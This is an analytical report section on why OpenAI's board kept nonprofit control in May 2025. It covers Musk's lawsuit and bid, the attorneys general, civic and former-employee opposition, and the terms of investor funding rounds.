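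While the lawsuit continued, Musk also sought "relator status" from California's attorney general, which allows a private person to sue in the state's name. He and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, wanted it partly because relators can sue under the self-dealing law they had invoked, but former board members cannot. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed that part of their case in March for this reason.

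Bonta's office refused Musk's request on 14 April. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general. She wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest, that a relator should generally have no personal stake in the outcome, and that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". OpenAI filed the letter with the federal court the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

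Musk's bid had therefore hurt him both in court and with Bonta's office. Gonzalez Rogers had written in a footnote to her March order that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm, since it is hard to argue that a charity's assets must stay where they are while offering to buy them. According to Tong, Musk's lawyer told Bonta's office that it had misunderstood, because Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. The office did not change its mind. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Noble wrote in June that the law provided no basis for reconsideration and that she was replying "as a courtesy".

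Bonta's refusal to join Musk's lawsuit made Musk less of a threat to OpenAI three weeks before the board reversed itself. Musk would have to prove his claim from his own emails, without the state's help. But Bonta had not cleared the December plan, since his investigation continued and he could still sue on California's behalf.

### The ruling of 1 May

Gonzalez Rogers issued her next important decision on 1 May, four days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss claims that they argued would fail even if everything Musk alleged was true. She dismissed nearly a dozen, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Dodge Musk’s Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025) lists false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty by OpenAI among the dismissed claims.

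She also dismissed the claim that the emails formed an express contract, but accepted that the founders' conduct might have created an implied one, under which OpenAI would operate as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) quotes both passages and stresses that the judge had decided only whether Musk's allegations were plausible. The post is by a lawyer who had been local counsel on a brief that former OpenAI employees filed in the case.

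Musk could also pursue claims of fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment, along with the trust claim that had survived in March. He could try to prove that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit some of these wrongs. The court set the jury trial for 30 March 2026.

The board had probably been considering the change before this ruling, although OpenAI's lawyers later dated its decision to May. The four days between the ruling and the announcement, two of them a weekend, left very little time to abandon one plan, work out another and discuss it with the attorneys general. At most, the ruling persuaded hesitant directors or brought the announcement forward.

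The new plan also did little to address many of the claims the judge had just allowed. Musk's fraud claims concerned promises he said the other founders had made years earlier to get his donations, and keeping the nonprofit in control in 2025 could not change whether those promises had been honest. The plan did help OpenAI with the implied-contract and trust claims, because its lawyers could now tell a jury that a nonprofit had controlled the business from the beginning and still did. Under the December plan, they would have had to explain how giving up control was consistent with whatever Altman had told Musk in 2017.

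### How the bid put a price on control

On 10 February 2025 Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent. Musk offered $97.375 billion for "all assets" of the nonprofit on behalf of a group of buyers. OpenAI formally rejected the offer within days. Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped the conversion.

Financial advisers were to decide how many PBC shares the nonprofit's interest was worth. The public had no market price to check their valuation against and, until Musk's letter, no offer either. After that, directors who accepted less than $97.4 billion in shares would have to explain why.

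In March, Meyer wrote that if the nonprofit received less than Musk had offered, the attorneys general might use the difference to argue that the restructuring was against the public interest. Piedmont Exedra similarly suggested that the bid had probably focused both attorneys general on what was at stake. The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted a new charity with assets of that value, which Piedmont Exedra noted would be larger than all but a handful of American foundations.

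By spring investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, the figure Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, gave for the company the day after the announcement. The arithmetic is simple:

$$\frac{97.4}{300}\approx 0.32$$

To match Musk's offer, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit about 32 percent of the company. At the previous autumn's valuation of $157 billion, the figure would have been about 62 percent. The rise in valuation since then had made the bid easier to match in shares, but 32 percent was still a large stake, and every additional share for the nonprofit would reduce the percentage held by Microsoft, other investors and employees.

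The 32 percent figure is only a rough benchmark for control. Musk bid for everything the nonprofit owned, including its claim on the business's profits and its power to direct the business, and he did not say how much he was offering for each. The control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for control, has to be estimated separately.

An invented example shows how the premium would have affected the deal. Suppose the company was worth $300 billion, the nonprofit's financial interest was worth $60 billion on its own, and control added 30 percent to that interest. The nonprofit should then get 26 percent of the shares if it gives up control, but only 20 percent if it keeps control, because nobody owes a premium for control they aren't buying. The extra $18 billion would come out of everyone else's holdings.

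OpenAI's lawyers made this argument to Bonta on 15 May. The April petition had cited Musk's bid as a reason to value the nonprofit's assets properly. In a footnote, the lawyers replied that the bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine, because the recapitalization "involves no change in control". They called the bid a pretext and repeated press descriptions of it as a "gambit", a "spoiler" and a "wrecking ball".

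The argument is sound about the control premium, but it doesn't settle the whole price, because the nonprofit was still giving up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. That right might be worth far more than anything Musk had offered if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped, or nothing if the company never reached the caps. The nonprofit needed fair compensation for it under either plan.

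Whether the bid was sincere mattered little, because even an insincere offer could cause trouble. Taylor knew this from chairing Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk offered $44 billion for that company and then tried to back out. Twitter's directors sued him and ultimately forced him to complete the purchase (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's directors couldn't assume that an official or a judge would ignore a $97.4 billion offer because the bidder had an ulterior purpose.

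### Was the saving a motive?

The lawyers' footnote shows that OpenAI understood the advantage ten days after its announcement, but not that the directors had it in mind when they made the decision. Lawyers look for every argument a client's decision allows, including ones that had nothing to do with why the client made it.

The evidence for a financial motive is circumstantial, but the motive fits the terms of the May plan unusually well. The board kept nonprofit control, the one asset whose sale would have required a control premium, and still replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. Someone trying to restructure the company as cheaply as possible might have chosen the same combination. The petitioners had also cited the amount of Musk's bid to Bonta less than a month before the decision.

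However, the bid was almost three months old by May, and the board had continued with its December plan in the meantime. OpenAI could also have dealt with the problem by giving the nonprofit more shares. Keeping nonprofit control would also cost money if investors would pay less for a company that a nonprofit could direct. A board that cared only about money would have had to compare that cost with the premium it was avoiding.

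Before the reversal, Meyer and Piedmont Exedra argued that the bid would make the December plan harder to price. They did not claim to know what the directors were thinking. The stronger claim, that OpenAI kept nonprofit control to avoid paying for it, is still an inference from who benefited. A valuation prepared for the board that spring, showing the nonprofit's share with and without control, would be much better evidence.

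A more modest possibility is that Musk's bid affected the decision indirectly, through the attorneys general. The board may have wanted to avoid arguing with them about the price of control anyway, and Musk's large, well-publicized offer would have made that argument harder.

### Altman's denial and the reply from Musk's lawyers

Reporters asked Altman on the 5 May press call whether the change had anything to do with Musk's lawsuit. He replied, "You all are obsessed with Elon, that's your job" (Love, 2025, *OpenAI Abandons For-Profit Model, Reaffirms Nonprofit Control*). He said that OpenAI was there to think about its mission, and that the mission had not changed.

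Oreskovic understood Altman to have said on the call that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision. In the words Love quoted, Altman changes the subject without answering. He may have been more direct elsewhere in the call. Either way, he could hardly have said that the lawsuit changed OpenAI's plans, because a judge had just sent fraud claims against him to trial and Musk's lawyers could have read such a statement to a jury.

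Oreskovic doubted the denial but cited no inside information. He thought OpenAI had wanted to end the pressure from several groups of critics at once, including Musk. That is a reasonable guess about a company with so many opponents, but it does little to establish how much Musk in particular influenced the board.

If OpenAI hoped its announcement would end Musk's lawsuit, it did not succeed. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, said the same evening that the case would continue (Hu, 2025, *Elon Musk to keep lawsuit against OpenAI despite nonprofit control statement*). He called the announcement "a transparent dodge" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Musk’s Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal ‘Changes Nothing’*). He argued that OpenAI had already transferred charitable assets for the benefit of Altman, investors and Microsoft, and would go on doing so. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit was a bad-faith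 attempt to slow it down (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control*).

Toberoff had to say that nothing had changed, because Musk would have had less reason to go to trial if he had got what he wanted. The statement was also hard to reconcile with the letter Musk's side had sent to Bonta's office three weeks earlier. If Musk would lose interest in buying OpenAI as long as its nonprofit structure stayed the same, then nonprofit control mattered to him. But Toberoff was right that the May plan did not address most of Musk's complaints. It did not reverse the 2019 restructuring or Microsoft's investments, and it removed more of the limits on private profit.

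The mismatch counts against the view that the board was trying to satisfy Musk. Its lawyers knew his claims well and could have predicted that he would continue the lawsuit. More plausibly, the board wanted to limit what he could win. Keeping the nonprofit in control would give a judge less reason to intervene and make OpenAI look less like the organisation described in his complaint.

Even so, much of the legal risk to OpenAI remained. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers again let the claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. She also allowed a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of fiduciary duty, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

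### What the 2026 trial added

By the time the trial opened in Oakland that spring, Musk had narrowed his case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict would be advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision (Fortune, 2026). If Musk won, she would consider remedies in a second phase. According to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, Altman and Brockman to lose their board seats, and more than $130 billion to go to the nonprofit.

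The lawyers spent a good deal of time on the February 2025 bid, but used it mostly as evidence about Musk. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, got Musk to confirm that he had made the offer with several for-profit investors. The Mendocino Voice took this to imply that Musk would also have run the assets as a business. Musk gave his best answer, "I did. I created OpenAI," when Savitt asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to pursue AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much.

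Taylor testified that the bid surprised him because it seemed to contradict Musk's lawsuit. The suit was supposedly about the nonprofit's purpose, he said, but the bid proposed that for-profit investors acquire the nonprofit. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, Taylor said the board rejected the offer because it didn't think one person should control the mission.

That answer is relevant to the May decision, though nobody asked Taylor to connect the two in the testimony Lopatto recorded. If the directors sincerely objected in February to giving a private owner control of the mission, they had at least one reason to value nonprofit control for its own sake. But in February they still planned to end nonprofit control and make the company's directors answer to shareholders. They could consistently oppose control by Musk while accepting control by a larger group of investors.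 Taylor's explanation is therefore better evidence of why they rejected Musk than of why they later kept nonprofit control.

Altman's testimony, too, was mainly about Musk's ambitions. He told the jury that Musk had wanted "total control" of a for-profit OpenAI at the start. When the founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Wang reported, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". The testimony explains why Altman opposed Musk's control in 2017, but the December 2024 plan came seven years later.

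No published account of the trial appears to contain testimony from either man, or an exhibit, explaining why the board changed its plan in May 2025. Neither side had much to gain from asking. A long discussion of the reversal would have reminded jurors that the nonprofit had kept control, which didn't help Musk. OpenAI wanted jurors to believe that the charity had always been in charge, and the same discussion would have drawn attention to the board's earlier proposal to give up control.

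Musk's lawyers attacked the terms of the final deal instead. Their expert witness, Schizer, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value to others in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury never had to decide whether he was right, but if he was, leaving the nonprofit in control meant that OpenAI didn't have to buy that control, but did not ensure that the nonprofit got a fair price for everything else.

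### A verdict about the calendar

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI in less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form dealt only with the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. The jurors concluded Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day and said substantial evidence supported it.

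OpenAI had argued that Musk knew about and supported its for-profit plans long before he sued. His own messages made that easier to believe. In 2022, after reports that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI, he texted Altman that the situation felt like "a bait and switch", and he did not sue for more than a year afterward.

Because Musk filed his claims too late, the jury did not decide whether his donations, which trial documents put at about $38 million, had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that nobody had promised OpenAI would always be a nonprofit. His testimony might have been important if the jurors had reached those questions.

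Musk said the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal as of early December 2026. Musk would have to overcome the finding that he sued too late before any court considered the trust claim.

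The lawsuit was a serious threat in May 2025, despite the later verdict. The directors knew that a judge had called the central question a toss-up and had refused to dismiss it. They did not know that a jury would decide the case on timing a year later. Even at the end of the trial, after the nonprofit had kept control and two states had agreed not to object, Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* described the lawsuit as "an existential threat to OpenAI".

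The jury's finding of delay also concerned events Musk had known about for years, such as the creation of the 2019 company and Microsoft's investments, rather than those the December plan would have produced. If the nonprofit had given up control in 2025, Musk could have argued that this was a new breach and that he had sued over it in time. He might have lost that argument too. But by keeping the nonprofit in control, the board prevented him from making it, and so may have strengthened the defence on which OpenAI eventually won.

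## Opposition from nonprofits, former employees and academics

Most of OpenAI's other organised opponents could not sue the company, bid for it or vote on its plans, so they appealed to officials with more power. About 60 California nonprofits, foundations and unions petitioned Bonta. Twelve former employees asked to address the judge in Musk's case. A group of academics, campaigners and former staff wrote to both attorneys general. They all opposed the December plan but wanted different alternatives, and not all of them wanted what the board announced on 5 May.

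### The California coalition

The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in the Bay Area, and LatinoProsperity, which campaigns to close the Latino wealth gap, led the coalition. They and 25 other organisations wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025, according to the foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). They asked him to let the conversion proceed only if the public got the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets.

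They had California's health insurers in mind. Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993, and under pressure from regulators it agreed to fund two new foundations with more than $3 billion in cash and stock. Health Net created another, the California Wellness Foundation, with $300 million and 80 percent of the new company's stock. In both cases the business became an ordinary company, and independent charities received much of its value. The heads of the California Wellness Foundation and The California Endowment, one of the Blue Cross foundations, signed the January letter. The policy had created the institutions they ran, so they knew it could work but were also naturally attached to it.

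On 9 April, the coalition filed San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), asking Bonta to investigate OpenAI with forensic accountants and then sue. The signatories wanted a court to freeze the restructuring, and they wanted a valuation of at least the $97.4 billion Musk had offered that included the nonprofit's right to direct the business. Under their plan, all the assets would then go to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". The coalition by then included several unions, among them the United Domestic Workers and the public affairs council of the California Teamsters. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta's office to respond.

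The petitioners argued that OpenAI could lawfully move its staff and research into a company in 2019 only because the nonprofit's board controlled that company. They cited federal tax cases such as *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003), in which a charitable hospital's tax exemption depended on whether it had kept control after partnering with a for-profit company. On this view, the December plan would remove the control that had made the 2019 structure legal.

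But they did not trust the board that held this control. They called it "captive" and pointed out that it had dismissed Altman in 2023 and failed to keep him out. They wanted the assets taken away from it, but on 5 May OpenAI announced that the same board would stay in charge. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, responded in a statement to the Associated Press that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to "an independent public trust" (San Francisco Foundation, *News Round-Up*). Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity, was still pressing Bonta in July, in *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (Aguilar, 2025).

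The board's concession was therefore a poor match for what the petition asked for. If the petition influenced the directors, it probably did so as a threat, because keeping nonprofit control was much cheaper for OpenAI than meeting the coalition's demands.

The coalition overstated how much was at stake. It told the press in San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that OpenAI held up to $300 billion in charitable assets, but that was investors' valuation of the whole company, including the interests of Microsoft, other investors and employees. In the petition, the coalition complained that the nonprofit could expect no more than 2 percent of the profits for the foreseeable future. The two claims are consistent only if control of the company, or its profits in the distant future, are worth a great deal.

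### A bill in the California legislature

For a few days the opponents also had an ally in the California legislature. On 24 March Diane Papan, a Democratic assembly member, proposed AB 501. The bill did not mention OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), but it covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. It would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, or from converting into a business corporation or a PBC.

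The ban on conversions might not have applied to the December plan, under which the nonprofit would have remained a nonprofit while its subsidiary became a PBC. The limit on sales would have been a bigger problem for OpenAI if a court had treated the exchange of the nonprofit's interest for shares as a sale.

Papan dropped the idea on 3 April. She replaced the bill's text with provisions on aircraft liens and did not announce the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, had signed a petition for the original bill, as had the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus wrote that Altman was rumoured to have called Papan shortly before the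 change. The bill became law in September 2026 as a measure on false lawsuits and liens, according to CalMatters' *AB 501*.

The legislature was no longer a threat to OpenAI when the coalition filed its petition six days after the amendment. The opponents had well-known supporters but too little political influence to keep a bill alive for two weeks, so in California they depended on Bonta.

### The former employees' brief

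On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Lessig, asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025).

Unlike the coalition, the former employees wanted OpenAI's own nonprofit to stay in charge. They wrote that a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also described nonprofit control as critical to recruiting and keeping talent. If that was true, OpenAI had attracted and kept staff partly through a promise it was preparing to break.

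One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration accusing Altman of lying to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. He had come to see OpenAI's charter as "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people. Markov told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes him more credible than critics with no money at stake, although he had joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

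OpenAI did not comment directly on what the brief alleged about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The former employees had claimed that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. OpenAI could have ended the argument by saying that the nonprofit would keep control, but it didn't. This suggests that the board had not yet decided to change the plan, less than four weeks before it announced the reversal.

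The judge rejected the former employees' brief in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), the 1 May decision that sent some of Musk's claims to trial. She did so because the brief made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her.

Gonzalez Rogers had been more receptive to Encode, an advocacy group whose brief she accepted. Encode applied to file it on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) backed only Musk's request for an injunction to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to the filing. Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025.

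On 15 May, after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers cited the former employees' brief in the company's defence. In their letter to Bonta, they quoted its praise of the 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission. The former employees had written those words to stop OpenAI from dismantling that structure.

### Not For Private Gain and the value of control

The Not For Private Gain campaign made the fullest legal case for keeping the nonprofit in control. Its letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), went to both Bonta and Jennings in April. According to Fortune, the letter came about two weeks after the coalition's petition, and so less than two weeks before the reversal.

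Page Hedley had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Nine other former employees signed with him, as did the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher. The law professors who signed included Lessig and Michael Dorff, who had called the March court order "a big win" for Musk. Five of the signatories had also joined the former employees' brief, and two worked for Encode. Because the campaigns shared so many people, counting the letters and briefs exaggerates how many independent critics OpenAI faced.

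Hedley and colleagues argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue the nonprofit's purpose. They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action by directors that clearly threatens the purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning the corporation has no power to take it.

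They argued that the nonprofit's most useful asset for this purpose was its control of one of the world's leading AI companies. The proceeds from selling that control could not buy comparable influence over AGI elsewhere, so a sale at any price would threaten the purpose. They compared such a sale to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

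This argument also counts against the coalition's remedy, because the coalition treated control as something OpenAI had to pay for, while Hedley and colleagues thought the nonprofit should not sell it at all. They also noticed that the December plan, as OpenAI had described it, offered the nonprofit shares for its economic interest but nothing for control.

OpenAI could answer that controlling a company matters little if it falls behind. Its charter says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. The signatories replied that the same charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. In their view, OpenAI was a better builder of AGI than its competitors because of its legal duty to humanity, which the December plan would have removed.

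Neither side could settle this without knowing whether OpenAI had to choose between nonprofit control and capital, which the signatories doubted. OpenAI had told the court that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the capped profit interests unfamiliar. That was a reason to replace the capped interests with shares, but Hedley and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying the capital structure also meant ending nonprofit control.

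The May plan treated the profit caps and nonprofit control separately, dropping the caps and keeping control. The signatories had not proposed this compromise. They wanted to keep the caps and wanted any AGI to belong to the nonprofit. But they had publicly identified the weakest part of OpenAI's case, which the board then conceded. The directors, or the lawyers for either state, could have noticed the same weakness without reading the letter.

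### Whether the letters changed anything

None of these groups could stop the restructuring, so they could only have influenced it through someone who could. The judge had turned down the former employees. Current employees had forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, but they staged no comparable revolt against the December plan, and the objections came from people who had already left. If these groups had any influence, it was most likely through the attorneys general.

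The coalition's letter of 29 January did not start the state investigations. Jennings was already reviewing the plan, and The Markup (2025) had reported Bonta's investigation six days before the coalition asked him to begin one. In April the petitioners wrote that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns that they and others had raised, and some earlier complaint may have prompted him. Catherine Bracy, who signed both the January letter and the petition, later wrote that campaigners had got California to intervene. Her claim is more plausible for what Bonta did after January than for his decision to investigate.

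The officials also probably didn't need the legal arguments. Bonta's deputy had already quoted the "irrevocably dedicated" clause to OpenAI in December, and Jennings's lawyers would have known *Oberly*, a leading case from their own state. The petitioners even cited Jennings's December brief in Musk's case when they described how OpenAI had rewritten its purpose to remove a commitment to open-source technology.

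The political support was probably more useful. Bonta is an elected official, and suing one of California's most valuable companies would have been risky, but a lawsuit would have been easier to defend after unions, large foundations and dozens of community groups had publicly asked him to file one. Their petition also made it harder for him to let the plan through quietly. The coalition did not petition Jennings, so for Delaware this argument rests mainly on the open letter.

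No official or director appears to have said publicly that a particular letter changed the outcome. Taylor came closest when he said the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general. Markov welcomed the decision on social media, but regretted that OpenAI had made it only after public pressure and the two states' involvement. Like the other critics, he was guessing at the board's motives from outside.

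The timing fits the view that public opposition played a supporting role. OpenAI had faced objections since December without changing course, and the state investigations alone had not stopped it. In April, while both investigations were still open, the public objections became much more organised. That would have strengthened Bonta and Jennings in any private talks about control, though it would have mattered far less if neither had been investigating.

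### OpenAI's answer to the petition

In their letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about a plan that the board had since changed. They also made arguments that did not depend on that change.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that in the 2019 restructuring the nonprofit received an equity stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much as the assets it gave the new company. They said that a charity may run a business that enriches employees and investors as long as it keeps control of the mission, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's 2019 structure and of nonprofit control in May 2025, but it would not have defended the December plan well, because the Mozilla Foundation controls its company.

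The lawyers also argued that several of the petitioners' precedents involved different circumstances. One involved telemarketers who had raised money under false pretences, and another involved a nonprofit accused of giving its assets to its own members for nothing. The lawyers did not discuss a more awkward case for them, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court held that a charity set up to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead, however desirable the clinics were. The petitioners had cited the case against OpenAI's retreat from open-source technology. It would have applied at least as well to a nonprofit that gave up controlling AGI to fund health care and education.

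The lawyers questioned the petitioners' motives indirectly, writing that some of the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Similar arguments don't prove a connection, since anyone challenging the restructuring would have used the same certificate of incorporation and charity law. The petitioners had used Musk's bid as a minimum valuation, but they wanted the assets to go to independent charities, not to him.

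Aguilar forwarded the letter to Obsolete, complaining that OpenAI was now "implying that we are working with Musk" and suggesting that the coalition was acting for commercial interests. He also forwarded a friendlier email in which OpenAI had offered individual coalition members a partnership based on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. The group of twelve former employees did include someone at a competitor, Markov, who worked at Anthropic.

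### Who the civic leaders were

On 15 April, OpenAI had named its own group of civic figures to advise its commission on the nonprofit's charitable work: Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper editor who led an education foundation; Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of the ONE Campaign against poverty. Daniel Zingale, another former executive of The California Endowment, convened the group. Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission was "only partly about philanthropy", given that OpenAI needed support in California for its restructuring.

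OpenAI is unlikely to have recruited the advisers in the six days after the petition, but the coalition had been campaigning publicly since January. Three of the advisers had also held senior roles at foundations linked to the coalition. Ross and Zingale had helped run The California Endowment, whose current president signed both of the coalition's letters to Bonta. Lozano had chaired the Weingart Foundation, which signed the January letter but not the April petition.

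Taylor could therefore have meant OpenAI's advisers, its critics or both when he thanked "civic leaders". OpenAI had appointed the commission to advise on charitable programmes, which both the December and May plans included, and not on who should control the company. Its members may have raised the subject of control privately. But if Taylor meant only them, he was crediting the decision about control to people who had not been appointed to advise on it.

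The wording of the documents points more toward the critics. The coalition had called its signatories "civic leaders" in its press release of 9 April. In a letter, OpenAI's lawyers referred to "the civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition". They also wrote that OpenAI had created the commission to "learn from civic leaders", which makes the commission's members the listeners, and that the commission had contacted every petitioner to ask for ideas about the nonprofit's work.

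That outreach would let OpenAI say it had heard from its opponents, but it's weak evidence of a discussion about control. Taylor wrote only of "hearing from" civic leaders, which could mean reading their petition. The lawyers claimed "consultation", which implies a conversation. In the email that Aguilar forwarded, OpenAI told coalition members that it "would welcome the chance to work with you", which reads more like an attempt to start a conversation.

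## What investors demanded and what they would accept

OpenAI had written the December plan largely for its investors, so its retreat on 5 May could have alarmed them. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that had promised the most money, said eight days later that it was content. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, made no public comment and went on bargaining until October. Neither company appears to have asked for the nonprofit to stay in control. But investors limited how much the board could concede, and their contract deadlines limited how long it could argue with the states.

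### Why investors wanted a new structure

OpenAI projected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion for 2024, according to documents cited by CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its competitors had much more to spend. In their letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

Investors had two complaints about OpenAI's capped-profit company. The first was about what they would own. The company sold limited claims on its profit instead of ordinary stock, and it would pay those claims in a set order, called a waterfall. Under the terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target return, according to testimony at the 2026 trial reported by California Insider. Microsoft's target was $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13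 billion it invested. GeekWire, which followed the trial by audio, reported that this target was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. A new investor had to understand all these terms to work out what their money would buy.

The second complaint was about who was in charge. The nonprofit's board surprised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2024) expected Microsoft to negotiate over its governance rights in any new structure. In September 2024, Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that investors were also worried that Altman owned no stake in the company.

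The December plan addressed both complaints, but the May plan addressed only the first. Whether OpenAI could switch to the May plan therefore depended on which complaint investors had written into their contracts.

### The October 2024 round

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It was the largest venture capital deal on record, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined. The investors had the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish restructuring within two years, by early October 2026.

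Accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI missed it. Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* described the investments as notes that would convert into shares, a little over 4 percent of the company, once OpenAI met the conditions. If it failed, the holders could demand repayment or try to negotiate a larger block of shares. The Peak, a business newsletter, relayed a New York Times report that the money would turn into debt. But in both versions, investors who had expected to own part of OpenAI would become creditors who could bargain with it.

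The repayment right was probably worth more as a threat than as a way of getting money out. By March 2025 SoftBank was prepared to value the company at $260 billion before adding its own money. At that price a $6.6 billion stake bought in October would have been worth about $10.9 billion:

$$6.6\times\frac{260}{157}\approx 10.9$$

An investor with that paper gain would rather have a bigger stake than a refund. If a lawsuit had lowered the valuation, investors might have preferred the refund, and OpenAI would have had to repay them just when it was least able to find the cash.

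### SoftBank's $40 billion

The next round was about six times as large and had a much shorter deadline. SoftBank signed the agreement on 31 March 2025 and published the main terms in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank would arrange up to $40 billion in two payments and expected other investors to supply up to $10 billion of that. The first payment, $10 billion, was due in April. The second, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances, and $10 billion if it did not.

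Press accounts gave different figures for what SoftBank could hold back. ProMarket (2025), citing the New York Times, wrote that the investment could fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls* (2025), citing the Financial Times, put the amount at risk at $10 billion. SoftBank's terms explain both figures:

| | Recapitalization on time | Recapitalization late |
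|---|---|---|
| First payment, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment, December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Whole round | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
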